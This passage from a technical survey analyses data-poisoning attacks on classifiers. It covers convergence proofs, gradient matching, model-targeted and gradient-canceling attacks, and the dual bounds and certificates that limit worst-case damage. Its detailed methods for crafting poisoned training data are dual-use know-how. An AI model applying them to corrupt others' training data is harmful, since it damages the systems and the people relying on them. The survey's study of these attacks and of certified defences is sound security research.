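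The server does not know which type of attack it will face, so it trains its policy in simulation against a range of attack types and later adapts the policy to the real attacker with a few gradient steps. The solution concept is an ε-first-order equilibrium, a joint stationary pair (θ, φ), where θ are the defender's policy parameters and φ are the attacker's. At this pair, neither player can gain more than ε, to first order, by moving its own parameters a distance of at most 1.

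As printed, the definition requires the defender's policy to be stationary against each attack type separately. Such a policy may not exist, because a change that helps against one type may hurt against another. The definition makes more sense if the defender's gain is averaged over the types, as it is in the value function that the algorithm tries to maximize.

The convergence theorem rests on these main assumptions:

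- The players' rewards are exactly opposed, up to scaling and a constant. Li and colleagues use this to apply a form of the envelope theorem, so that they need not invert a Hessian to account for the attacker's reply. The assumption suits an attacker who simply wants to raise the model's loss. It does not fit backdoor attacks well, because a backdoor can succeed while the loss on clean data stays low.
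- All the relevant gradients change at bounded rates, and the noise in their estimates is bounded.
- The players' rewards satisfy a "Stackelberg PL condition" in φ. For the attacker, the squared gradient in φ must be at least 2μ times the distance to the best achievable reward.

The printed PL condition for the defender's reward also refers to its maximum over φ. This is probably a misprint for the minimum, because with opposed rewards the attacker's best reply minimises the defender's reward. If both conditions held as printed, the attacker's choice would not matter whenever the best reply lies inside the allowed set.

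Under these assumptions, the algorithm reaches an ε-first-order equilibrium in expectation after about ε⁻² updates of the defender's policy. Each update takes about log(1/ε) attacker steps and uses batches of about ε⁻⁴ simulated runs of federated training. Ignoring constants, the total is at least ε⁻⁶ runs, or a million at ε = 0.1.

The guarantee depends mainly on the PL assumption, which means that an attacker who reaches a stationary policy has found the best possible reply. The one-weight attack violates this assumption. At δ = 0.414 the gradient is zero but the damage is 0.708 below the maximum, so no positive μ can satisfy the PL inequality. Li and colleagues acknowledge "the lack of theoretical justifications for the PL condition in the literature". They rely instead on an earlier experiment in which the rewards in a related form of reinforcement learning appeared to satisfy the condition.

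The theorem also concerns a version of the algorithm that uses second derivatives of the defender's reward. Li and colleagues propose a simpler version for practical use, Reptile, that leaves these out. Good results with Reptile are evidence that the defence works, but they don't test the theorem.

### Does neural network training satisfy the PL condition?

The arguments that neural networks satisfy the PL condition mostly support a local version of it. The two papers by Masiha's team cite studies in which the minimisers of overparameterised networks formed connected sets, which fits the geometry the papers assume. However, connectedness does not show how steeply the loss rises away from the minimisers, which is what the PL condition constrains.

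A tiny network shows both the appeal of the local condition and its limits. Let the model multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and train it on one example with input 1 and a label δ that the attacker chooses. The training loss is ½(ab − δ)², and its gradient satisfies

‖∇ℓ‖² = 2(a² + b²)ℓ.

The PL inequality therefore holds wherever a² + b² is at least μ. If δ = 1, every minimiser has a² + b² of at least 2, so the inequality holds comfortably around all of them. But it fails near a = b = 0, which is a saddle point with a loss of ½. *Select-then-differentiate* rules out such saddles by requiring every stationary point away from the minimisers to be a local maximum.

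The attacker can also weaken the condition by changing the data. At δ = 0.01, some minimisers have a² + b² as low as 0.02, so μ can be at most 0.02. At δ = 0, no positive μ works near the origin. A guarantee for poisoning needs one μ that holds for every allowed perturbation, so measuring μ on clean data alone is not enough.

Classification losses can also violate the PL condition. With a single weight and one correctly labelled example, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it. At w = 10, the loss is about 0.000045 and the squared gradient is about 0.000000002. The PL inequality then holds only if μ is below 0.00003, and this limit keeps shrinking as training continues. A penalty on large weights gives the loss a minimum in this example, but the penalty alone does not guarantee that a deep network satisfies the PL condition.

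Experiments with neural networks do not settle whether these conditions hold. Chen and colleagues ran their method on a five-layer ReLU network, and Wu and colleagues ran theirs on a recurrent network. Neither network satisfies the convexity assumptions of the corresponding theorem, so these successes show that the algorithms can work outside their theory. A more direct test would measure the ratio of the squared gradient norm to the excess training loss at many weight settings and for many perturbations, including the final attack. This test could refute a proposed μ with a single low ratio, but it could not prove that μ holds at unsampled points.

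### Checking a claim that an attack converges

When a paper claims that an attack converges, a reader can first check which kind of stationary point its theorem covers. The theorem may concern a stationary point of F, F_T or V, a stationary joint pair, or a KKT point of a reformulated problem, and it may use Clarke or Goldstein stationarity instead of a gradient test. If the learner can have several minimisers, the paper should also state who chooses among them.

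The reader can next check whether the victim in the experiments satisfies the assumptions. For logistic regression with a squared penalty, the reader can calculate μ from the penalty and estimate κ. If κ is 500 and the smoothness constant is of order κ³, a theorem that requires steps of length 1/κ³ does not cover a run with steps of 0.1. If the victim is a neural network and the theorem assumes strong convexity or the PL condition, the theorem usually concerns a different learner from the one in the experiments. It also matters whether the experiments change the analysed algorithm, for example by dropping second derivatives, fixing the number of inner steps or rescaling gradients.

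Finally, a paper can report how close its attack came to a stationary point. For a smooth F, this means reporting the gradient mapping at the final perturbation, along with a bound on the hypergradient error. A plateau in the victim's error is a poor substitute, because the error also levels off when the steps become too small or when the attacker reaches a flat region like the one in the lasso example.

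## Guarantees about where the victim's training ends

A proof that the attacker's search has converged concerns the perturbation. It does not establish where a real victim's training will end, because the victim may differ from the learner in the proof. Some researchers therefore study when ordinary training will lower the attacker's loss along the way, or when it must end at weights the attacker chose in advance.

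### When training lowers the attacker's loss

Suppose the attacker wants the trained model to assign a chosen wrong label to one test image, the target. The adversarial loss, A(w), is the model's loss on the target with that label, so U(w) = −A(w). The victim never trains on the target and only tries to lower the training loss ℓ.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, work out when gradient descent on ℓ also lowers A. Let c be the cosine of the angle between ∇A and ∇ℓ, both taken with respect to the weights. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they conflict. If A has smoothness constant L, the smoothness inequality used for projected ascent shows that a training step of length η gives

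A(w⁺) ≤ A(w) − ηc‖∇A‖‖∇ℓ‖ + (L/2)η²‖∇ℓ‖².

The adversarial loss therefore falls whenever c is positive and

η < 2c‖∇A‖ / (L‖∇ℓ‖).

If the adversarial gradient has norm 1, the training gradient has norm 2, the cosine is 0.2 and L is 10, any step below 0.02 lowers the adversarial loss. (Geiping and colleagues use a looser inequality, which gives 0.01. The condition in their main text also has the two norms the wrong way round and would allow steps up to 0.04, but their proof has them in the right order.)

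If the victim always takes half the largest allowed step, each step lowers A by at least c²‖∇A‖²/(2L). Since A cannot fall below zero, ‖∇A‖ must shrink towards zero as long as c stays above some fixed positive number. The victim then approaches a stationary point of the adversarial loss, even though it never trains on the target. The guaranteed drop is c² times that of gradient descent on A, so a cosine of 0.2 makes the worst-case number of steps 25 times as large.

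The limit also requires that the steps do not become negligible compared with the largest allowed step, a condition the published proposition omits. Suppose the training loss is ½w², the adversarial loss is ½(w + 1)², and the learner starts at w = 3 with a learning rate of 0.1. Both slopes are positive until w reaches 0, so the cosine is always 1, and every step lowers the adversarial loss. But training converges to w = 0, where the training gradient is zero and the adversarial loss still has a slope of 1.

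If training does end where ∇A is zero, the hypergradient −JᵀH⁻¹∇U is also zero, so the perturbation is stationary for the hyper-objective F. The converse is false, since at δ = 0.414 in the one-weight example, F is stationary but U still has a slope of 0.207 in w. The alignment result therefore guarantees more than stationarity in δ, but it requires a condition that the attacker cannot easily enforce.

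### Alignment at a single set of weights

The theorem assumes that the cosine is positive at all but a finite number of training steps. Gradient matching, the attack in *Witches' Brew*, optimises the cosine at only one set of weights, those of a model already trained on clean data. It slightly alters some training images that already have the attacker's chosen label, so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as ∇A. This avoids differentiating through training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would take more than 500 GPU days with MetaPoison, whereas gradient matching took less than four GPU hours.

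The attack also aligns only the poisoned images' gradient, while the theorem concerns the gradient of the whole training set. Suppose 1 percent of the images are poisoned and their average gradient is perfectly aligned with ∇A. If the clean images' average gradient has norm 1 and a cosine of −0.1 with ∇A, the overall cosine is positive only if the poisoned images' average gradient, despite its perfect alignment, also has a norm greater than 9.9.

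Geiping and colleagues checked the alignment during training by averaging the cosine over the batches in each epoch (one pass through the data). The average stayed positive throughout for a poisoned ResNet-18, but started positive and then turned negative for a clean one. This supports their explanation, but the average can be positive even if the cosine is negative at some steps. The victims also used momentum and small random batches, which the theorem does not cover.

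In the main experiments, an attack succeeded if a newly trained victim gave the target the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 1 percent of the training images by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Over ten targets with eight victims each, gradient matching succeeded 90 percent of the time against ResNet-18, compared with 42.5 percent for MetaPoison. On a standard benchmark with a limit of 8 levels, gradient matching succeeded 45 percent of the time against ResNet-18, the architecture used to compute the poison, but only 8 percent of the time against VGG11. Computing the poison on a mixture of architectures raised the VGG11 rate to 35 percent.

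The victim's training procedure also mattered. Many learners randomly crop and flip their training images, which changes the gradients they follow, and the attack has to stay aligned with those changed gradients. In one CIFAR-10 test, every attack succeeded when neither side cropped or flipped images. Success fell to 32.5 percent when only the victim did, and recovered to 91.25 percent when the attacker allowed for it.

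Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested whether matching the gradient's length as well as its direction helps. The attacker had ten photographs of a car and wanted the victim to misclassify other photographs of it, taken from different angles. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate across four architectures rose from 64 percent with direction alone to 83 percent with a combined measure. Matching by Euclidean distance alone also did well on CIFAR-10, but on a 100-class subset of ImageNet it succeeded 17 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for direction alone and 56 percent for the combined measure.

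To try to come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, an attacker can periodically retrain the model on the current poison and align the gradients at the new weights. More retraining improved the attack in the car experiments, but on the standard benchmark it lowered average success from 38 to 24 percent, and Chen and colleagues had no explanation for the drop. Even with retraining, the method aligns the gradients at only one point at a time, because each retraining replaces the old weights.

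### Choosing the final weights in advance

Target-parameter attacks start from the other end. The attacker first picks harmful weights, w_p, and then looks for data that make the training gradient vanish there. If there are q poisoned points for every clean one, the condition is

(average clean gradient at w_p) + q × (average poisoned gradient at w_p) = 0.

Suppose the attacker in the one-weight example wants the learner to end at w = −1. The clean point contributes w − 1 = −2 to the gradient there. A poisoned point with label 1 contributes δ(wδ − 1), which at w = −1 is −δ² − δ. This is largest at δ = −½, where it equals ¼, so the attacker needs at least eight poisoned points to cancel the −2. With eight copies of δ = −½, the training loss is strictly convex and has zero slope only at w = −1, so any learner who trains to the minimum ends there, whatever the starting weight.

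There is no such assurance for a neural network, because the chosen weights are only one of many stationary points. In the tiny network with training loss ½(ab − δ)², the gradient is zero at the saddle point a = b = 0 even without poison. However, training from a = b = 0.1 with δ = 1 moves away from that point towards ab = 1.

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives an attack on convex learners that provably approaches any attainable target, meaning any weights that some training set could produce. The attacker trains a model on the current data, finds the point on which that model's loss most exceeds the target model's loss, adds this point to the data and repeats. If the penalty is strongly convex and the loss changes at a bounded rate, the largest remaining difference in loss shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/T, where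 T is the number of added points. The proof treats the added points as a sequence of losses in online learning, where the learner updates after each loss, and uses a known limit on how much worse such a learner can do than a fixed model.

The guarantee requires the attacker to find the worst point exactly at each round. That is feasible for a support vector machine, but for logistic regression the search is not concave, and Suya and colleagues used a local optimiser with random restarts. The logistic regression experiments therefore fall outside the guarantee, although the attack still worked well in them. In one test on census data, the attacker wanted the model to misclassify a group of people whom it had correctly labelled as having low incomes. Accuracy on this group fell from 100 to 0.5 percent, while an earlier target-parameter attack with the same number of points left it at 95.8 percent.

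*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker who controls gradients directly may not be able to reach any more final models than one who can only supply false data. The paper studies federated learning in which each participant keeps a personal model that a penalty ties to the shared one. A malicious participant can steer the shared model to a target by sending arbitrary gradients that converge if and only if false data can bring the model arbitrarily close to that target. The result assumes that losses are convex and that an honest participant with enough data would learn the model they want. Under these assumptions, the attacker can work out which personal model would exert the same pull on the shared model as the false gradients, then fabricate enough data to make the system learn it.

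*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) shows that, in a worst-case setting, an attacker can turn malicious gradients into data points that reduce a neural network's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

### How much poison a target needs

Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoning points the attacker needs. For the target weights w_p to be the learner's minimum, no other weights can have a lower total loss, so the poison has to make up for any advantage that other weights have on the clean data. Ignoring the penalty, suppose some other weights have a total clean loss 500 lower than the target's, and the loss on any single poisoning point is at most 2 lower at the target than at those weights. The attacker then needs at least 250 points.

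In a second census test, on a support vector machine with 15,682 training examples, the attack used 1,866 points. Producing the same model required at least 1,667, so the attack was close to the minimum. In a test on distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, an attack that aimed for 5 percent error used 1,737 points, while the lower bound was 874, which leaves more room for improvement. Each bound applies only to producing one particular model. That target model was chosen with a heuristic, and a different one might do the same damage with fewer poisoning points.

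Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive a threshold that needs no training at all. In logistic regression, the inner product of the weights with one point's gradient is −t/(1 + eᵗ), where t is large when the model classifies the point correctly and with confidence. This quantity is never below about −0.278, however extreme the point. If the inner product of w_p with the average clean gradient is positive, the poison has to cancel it, so

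q ≥ τ = ⟨w_p, average clean gradient⟩ / 0.278.

If the inner product is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 36 poisoned points per 100 clean ones to make w_p a stationary point, however it chooses them. Above the threshold, suitable poison exists for a binary linear model if the attacker can choose the features freely. For neural networks, meeting the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the poison must also cancel the gradients of the earlier layers.

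Regression with squared error has no such threshold when the attacker controls both features and labels, because a single point can have an arbitrarily large gradient. In the one-weight example, moving the learner to w = −1 takes eight points with label 1, but only one point with feature 1 and label −3.

Lu and colleagues build the poison with an attack called Gradient Canceling, which adjusts the poisoned points to make the total gradient at w_p as small as possible. They chose most of the targets by directly altering a clean model's weights to do as much damage as possible within a limit on the change. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, after they retrained the victims from scratch.

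| Victim and data | τ | Target weights | Gradient Canceling, q = 0.03 | Gradient Canceling, q = τ | TGDA, q = 0.03 | Gradient matching, q = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 70.87 | 22.97 | 69.66 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 24.78 | 9.55 | 23.77 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 19.98 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 22.79 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

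With about as many poisoned points as clean ones, the victims did nearly as badly as the target weights. Even 3 percent poison, far below the threshold, did much more damage than the other attacks. So an unreachable target is no evidence of safety, because training may end at other weights that are almost as harmful. The thresholds in the table come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative. The proven thresholds are about a quarter of those values for the ten-class tasks and about an eleventh for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but they are still well above 3 percent.

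The comparison also depends on which images are allowed. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned points to the range of the clean data, the accuracy drop for logistic regression at 3 percent poisoning halved to about 11 points. Engstrom and colleagues also allowed only valid pixel values in their CIFAR-10 test, where Gradient Canceling did little damage.

### Learners with constraints

Constraints put kinks in the learner's solution, which can leave an attacker without a gradient to follow towards the target weights. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses semi-derivatives, which can exist at a kink because each is the rate of change in one direction only. (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems.)

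In the earlier example, the learner minimises ½(w − δ)² over weights from 0 to 1. If the attacker wants w = 0.5, then at the kink at δ = 0, the squared distance to the target falls at a rate of 1 as δ increases and stays the same as δ decreases. There is therefore no derivative at the kink, but the attacker can still see that δ should increase. With many weights, the method finds these rates by solving a small quadratic problem, which approximates how the constrained solution responds to a change in the data.

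The convergence proof assumes that the distance to the target is strongly convex as a function of the data. Wang and colleagues suggest that using the squared distance ensures this, but the squared distance is convex in the weights and need not be convex in δ. Semi-derivatives handle kinks, but the method can still stop at a poor stationary point. If the attacker in the example starts at δ = −0.2, the learner's weight stays at 0 for small moves in either direction, so both semi-derivatives are zero and the method stops, even though δ = 0.5 would reach the target exactly.

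The experiment used a support vector machine that predicts whether a car will change lanes from two features, its sideways speed and spacing from other vehicles. The clean model's weights for these features were −7.64 and −13.34, and the attacker wanted them to be equal. The semi-derivative method achieved this by slightly changing four data points, while a gradient method stopped after a few iterations. This is a small test with one model, and Wang and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

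### Predicting which attacks survive retraining

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such quantities predict the success of gradient matching. They first attacked 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, once for each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight new victims per attack. The success rate averaged 79 percent but varied widely between attacks. Of the attacks, 59 percent worked on all eight victims, while 17 percent worked on fewer than 40 percent of their victims.

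Xu and colleagues then computed two predictors from clean models alone. The first, the poisoning distance, is the shortest single gradient step that makes the clean model give the target the wrong label. The second is Lu and colleagues' threshold, with w_p set to the weights after that step. For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that was hardest to induce with the easiest one.

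Each predictor ranked the two labels correctly in eight of the ten classes. For horses, both were wrong because the easier label had the larger distance and the higher threshold. The average thresholds ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 percent, all below the attack's budget of 1 percent, yet average success for these labels ranged from 57 to 99 percent. In every case, the thresholds varied between images by more than their average. Exceeding the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a particular attack will work. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it concerns whether poison can make one exact set of weights stationary, while gradient matching succeeds if training ends at any weights that misclassify the target.

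A simpler predictor of attack success is how consistently clean models classify the target correctly during training. Among aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on the 50 most consistently classified images and 94 percent of the time on the 50 least consistently classified. But over 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between consistency and success was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet there was no consistent relationship, which Xu and colleagues attribute to underfitting.

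## How far a stationary attack is from the worst possible attack

An attack that works on a retrained victim proves that an attacker can do at least that much damage. The worst allowed attack may do far more. In the one-weight example, δ = 3 passes every first-order test with a clean loss of 0.18, while the worst attack causes a loss of 0.729. To find out how much worse things could get, someone has to prove that no allowed perturbation exceeds a certain level of damage. Optimisers call such a proven level a dual bound. The optimality gap compares it with the best attack found:

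gap = (dual bound − damage of the best attack) / damage of the best attack.

If the gap is 0.2, the worst attack is at most 20 percent more damaging than the best one found.

Stationarity, near-optimality and safety are easy to confuse, but certifying each requires different evidence. A gradient mapping at the final perturbation is enough to certify that an attack is stationary, but it describes only the immediate surroundings of that perturbation. Certifying that an attack is near-optimal requires a dual bound close to the damage the attack does. Certifying that a model is safe within a budget requires no attack, only a dual bound below the damage the defender can tolerate. In the one-weight example, a dual bound of 1.125 certifies safety for a defender who can tolerate a clean loss of 1.2, even though it leaves a gap of 54 percent. No certificate is possible for a defender who can tolerate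 only 0.7, because an attack that does more damage exists.

### Branch-and-bound on the one-weight example

Branch-and-bound splits the set of allowed attacks into pieces and quickly computes an upper bound on the damage possible in each. It discards any piece whose bound is no higher than the damage of an attack already found, then splits the remaining pieces again.

Interval arithmetic is one way to get bounds with little computation. It replaces every number in a formula with a range. The learner's answer is w\* = (1 + δ)/(1 + δ²). For δ between −3 and 3, the numerator lies between −2 and 4 and the denominator between 1 and 10, so w\* lies between −2 and 4. The clean loss ½(w\* − 1)² is then at most 4.5. This bound is correct but more than six times the true maximum, because interval arithmetic lets the two appearances of δ vary independently. To reach w\* = 4, δ would have to be 3 in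 the numerator and 0 in the denominator.

Suppose the attacker has already tried δ = −2, which gives a clean loss of 0.72. If we split the budget at −1, 0 and 1, rule out all but one piece, and then split that piece at −2, we get the following bounds.

| Piece | Range for w\* | Upper bound on clean loss | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 2 | split at −2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | discard |
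| 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 | discard |
| 1 to 3 | 0.2 to 2 | 0.5 | discard |
| −3 to −2 | −0.4 to −0.1 | 0.98 | keep |
| −2 to −1 | −0.5 to 0 | 1.125 | keep |

The dual bound for the whole budget is now 1.125. Cutting the remaining pieces to a length of ½ lowers it to 0.855, and a length of ¼ lowers it to 0.781, which is 7 percent above the true maximum. At a length of 1/32, the gap is below 1 percent. The search uses no gradients, so the poor local maxima at 0.414 and 3 cannot trap it, but they can slow it down. For example, an attacker whose best attack so far was δ = 3 could not have discarded any piece in the table, because every bound exceeds 0.18.

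With many variables, the search space splits into too many pieces to check one by one. Halving the range of each of the 784 features of a single poisoned digit image produces about 10²³⁶ pieces. Global solvers therefore depend on bounds tight enough to discard huge regions at once.

Much of the difficulty in poisoning problems comes from products of two unknowns, such as a weight times a poisoned feature. Solvers usually replace each product with four linear inequalities known as a McCormick envelope. If both factors lie between 0 and 1 and both equal ½, the envelope allows any value from 0 to ½, although the true product is ¼. Splitting one factor's range at ½ makes the envelope exact at that point. Tighter limits on the factors give tighter envelopes, which is why much of the work on dual bounds goes into finding such limits.

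### Poisoned logistic regression

In late 2026, Moreira Costa and colleagues tried to find the worst possible attack on logistic regression, not just a stationary one. The attacker adds points with fixed labels and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1, to maximise the loss on the clean training data. Because the learner's training loss is strongly convex, the researchers can replace the learner's problem exactly with the condition that the gradient of that loss is zero. The bilevel problem then becomes a single maximisation over the poisoned features and the weights, which a global solver can work on directly.

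The direct version is hard to bound because the gradient contains a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, for every training point. The researchers removed the sigmoids with convex conjugacy. Let θ measure how wrong the model is about a point, so that the point's loss is log(1 + e^θ), and let α be the slope of that loss. For any θ and any α between 0 and 1,

log(1 + e^θ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αθ ≥ 0,

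and the left side is zero only when α is the correct slope. At θ = 0, for example, α = ½ gives zero and α = 0.9 gives 0.37. The reformulation lets the solver choose every α freely but requires the sum of these expressions over all points to be at most zero. Since none of them can be negative, each must be zero, and every α is then correct.

The zero-gradient condition also lets the solver replace the sum of the αθ terms with a multiple of the squared length of the weights, which makes this requirement convex. Replacing the poisoned features with α times those features then makes the zero-gradient condition linear. The only remaining nonconvex parts are products involving the poisoned points.

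Moreira Costa and colleagues tested both versions on eight data sets, with poison equal to 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the training set. They ran each version with two sets of limits on the variables, for a total of 128 one-hour runs with the solver SCIP. SCIP did not prove that the attack was optimal in any run. The table shows some results for the 5 percent budget with the simpler limits. All figures except the gap are total losses on the clean training data.

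| Data set | Best attack found | Dual bound, direct version | Bound from zero weights | Dual bound, convex version | Gap, convex version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 45.6 | 3,016.9 | 149.0 | 73.8 | 62.1% |
| Smarket (stock index) | 262.0 | 9,190.6 | 273.1 | 272.9 | 4.2% |
| fgl (forensic glass) | 33.4 | 475.4 | 46.4 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 210.0 | 9,856.9 | 300.1 | 248.6 | 18.4% |
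| Spambase (spam) | 913.0 | 48,918.4 | 1,004.4 | 967.4 | 6.0% |

The bound from zero weights needs no solver. A learner can always set every weight to zero, which gives a loss of log 2 per training point, so the trained model's total loss cannot be higher than that. For Biopsy, with 205 clean and 10 poisoned points, the bound is 149. In an hour, the direct version never improved on this bound for any data set or budget, while the convex version always did, with gaps from 4.2 to 78.3 percent. The gaps tended to grow with the budget; on fgl, the gap rose from 9.5 percent at the smallest budget to 27.8 percent at the largest.

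The gap on Smarket looks small because the formula divides by the total loss, most of which was there before the attack. Without poison, the classifier was right only 51 percent of the time. A model that assigns probability one half to each class has a loss of about 260 on the 375 clean points. The best attack raises that only to 262, and the dual bound does not rule out a further increase of 11.

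A gap can come from a weak attack or a loose bound, and these experiments cannot fully distinguish the two. A loose bound seems the more likely cause. On Biopsy at 5 percent, changing the formulation moved the dual bound from 3,017 to 74, while three of the four runs found attacks with an objective value of 45.6 and the other found 43.8. Local search, which takes little compute, also did about as well as the hour-long global runs where a rough comparison is possible. On Spambase, local search from five random starts reached losses of about 908 and 998 at the smallest and largest budgets, averaged over five data splits. The global runs used one of those splits and reached 913 and 999. The local attacks may therefore be close to the best possible. But similar results from similar searches are weak evidence of that, and the worst possible attack on Biopsy could still be up to 62 percent more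 damaging than the best one found.

The Biopsy bound also shows that a dual bound can guarantee little about safety. A misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2, so a total loss of 73.8 allows at most 106 of the 205 clean training points to be misclassified, which guarantees only 48 percent accuracy on those points. The local attack at this budget lowered test accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points on average.

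A strict certificate would also have to account for two numerical issues. The tighter variable limits came from an ordinary numerical solver, so they are accurate only to within its tolerance. The convex version keeps each α at least 10⁻⁸ away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, which slightly shrinks the set of attacks that the bound covers.

### Ridge regression with categories

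Finding a provably worst attack can be hard even for ridge regression, which has a squared loss and a formula for the trained weights. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose both numerical features and categorical ones, such as a house's neighbourhood. Each category is a yes-or-no variable, and exactly one per feature must be "yes". The commercial solver Gurobi found a proven optimum only with one poisoned point and at most two features of each type. With three poisoned points, its solutions were no better than those from locally optimising the numerical features alone.

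Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore used a heuristic for realistic problems. It alternates between optimising the numbers locally and switching categories in whichever direction increases the error. When the model used all the features, the heuristic produced a training error on house prices 5 to 9 percent higher than an earlier attack that left the categories fixed. With a weaker penalty on the weights, the error was higher by an average of 22 percent with 4 percent poison and 36 percent with 20 percent poison. The earlier attack was also locally optimised, so these differences are direct evidence that a local search can miss much of the possible damage when it holds some of the attacker's choices fixed. The researchers say they do not know how close their own attack is to optimal.

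They also derived limits on the learner's weights to help the solver. A limit that is too tight can exclude the best attack and make a "proven" optimum wrong. The published proof works only if the clean data constrain every combination of weights strongly relative to the penalty. That condition fails when there are two or more categorical features. Adding 1 to all the weights of one feature and subtracting 1 from all the weights of another changes no prediction, so the data don't constrain that combination at all.

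### Encoding every training step

The two regression studies bound F, the damage to a learner that reaches the minimum. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* instead bounds the T-step objective F_T. It writes the choice of poison, every gradient step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The problem has continuous variables, such as the weights after each step, and binary variables, such as whether the attacker has changed a particular point or whether that point is inside the margin, where the hinge loss has a nonzero slope.

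The method is sound (it never certifies a false claim) and complete (given enough time, it can certify any true one). If it stops early, any solution the solver has found is still a working attack, and any dual bound is still a valid certificate. The solver can also start from the result of an existing gradient attack, which helps it discard pieces sooner.

The certificate holds only for one starting point, one data order and one set of training choices such as the learning rate. Unlike a bound on F for a strongly convex learner, it does not cover a victim who trains with a different random seed.

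The experiments used linear models and a limit of one hour on eight processor threads:

- On Iris, a flower data set with 80 training points and four features, the attacker could replace eight points with anything in a bounded region. Training took 16 steps. Tighter limits on the variables brought the dual bound down faster but hardly helped to find better attacks. Adding a local search over which points to poison found strong attacks quickly and substantially shortened the proof of optimality.
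- On a diabetes data set with 320 training points and ten features, the attacker could shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 and tried to keep the training loss high throughout training. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.
- On Halfmoons, an artificial data set of 100 training points in two interleaved crescents, the attacker could flip labels. The solver proved optimality only for fewer than six flips.

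Six flips is a small number, and for up to four flips out of 100 labels, retraining on every combination would be enough to settle the question. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. The exact method is more useful when the attacker changes features by continuous amounts, because it is impossible to retrain on every possible change.

### Bounding the weights instead of the data

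Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) give up completeness to handle larger models. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, they compute a set that contains every weight setting the learner could reach under any allowed perturbation. The worst damage over that set is at least as large as the worst damage an allowed perturbation of the data can cause, so it is a valid dual bound. The simplest version keeps one interval per weight and updates it with interval arithmetic at every training step.

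The one-weight example shows how loose the interval bounds can become. Suppose the learner starts at w = 0 with learning rate 0.1, and δ can be anything from −3 to 3. After one step, the computed interval for w is exact, from −0.2 to 0.4. After two steps it is −0.8 to 1.18, although the true range is only −0.20 to 0.45. The width then roughly doubles at every step. After ten steps the interval runs from about −389 to 391, while the true range is −0.21 to 0.92. The resulting bound on the clean loss is about 76,000, although the true maximum is still 0.729.

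*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) addresses this by solving each training step exactly. For every weight, it finds the smallest and largest values that one step can produce, given the intervals from the previous step. In the example, this accounts for the same w and the same δ appearing several times in the update. After ten steps the interval is −0.21 to 0.98, and the bound on the clean loss is 0.729, correct to three decimal places.

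With many weights, separate intervals lose more information because they don't record which weights tend to move together. Sosnin and colleagues measured this on 128 Halfmoons points, with a ten-weight model, 14 training steps and an attacker who could flip one label. The table gives the combined width of the ten intervals.

| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
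| Linear relaxation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Exact within each step, intervals between steps | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Exact for the whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

The third row takes the same approach as Lorenz and colleagues. Most of the looseness there comes from passing only intervals from one step to the next. Sosnin and colleagues also trained a model for each of the 128 possible flips and found that every endpoint of the exact intervals matched at least one of these models.

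The looseness matters most when the attacker is strong. Lorenz and colleagues compared certified accuracy, the share of test points that the model provably still gets right whatever the attacker does. On a similar crescent data set where the attacker could shift every feature by 0.0001, their method, an earlier one called FullCert and the 2024 version of Abstract Gradient Training all certified 83 to 84 percent. When the shift was 0.01, they certified 81.4, 71.5 and 69.0 percent respectively. Lorenz and colleagues' method has to solve two nonconvex optimisation problems per weight at every step, which would be two million problems per step for a network with a million weights. In the first two steps of one experiment, the solver explored 4 branches in the easiest setting and 174,552 in the hardest.

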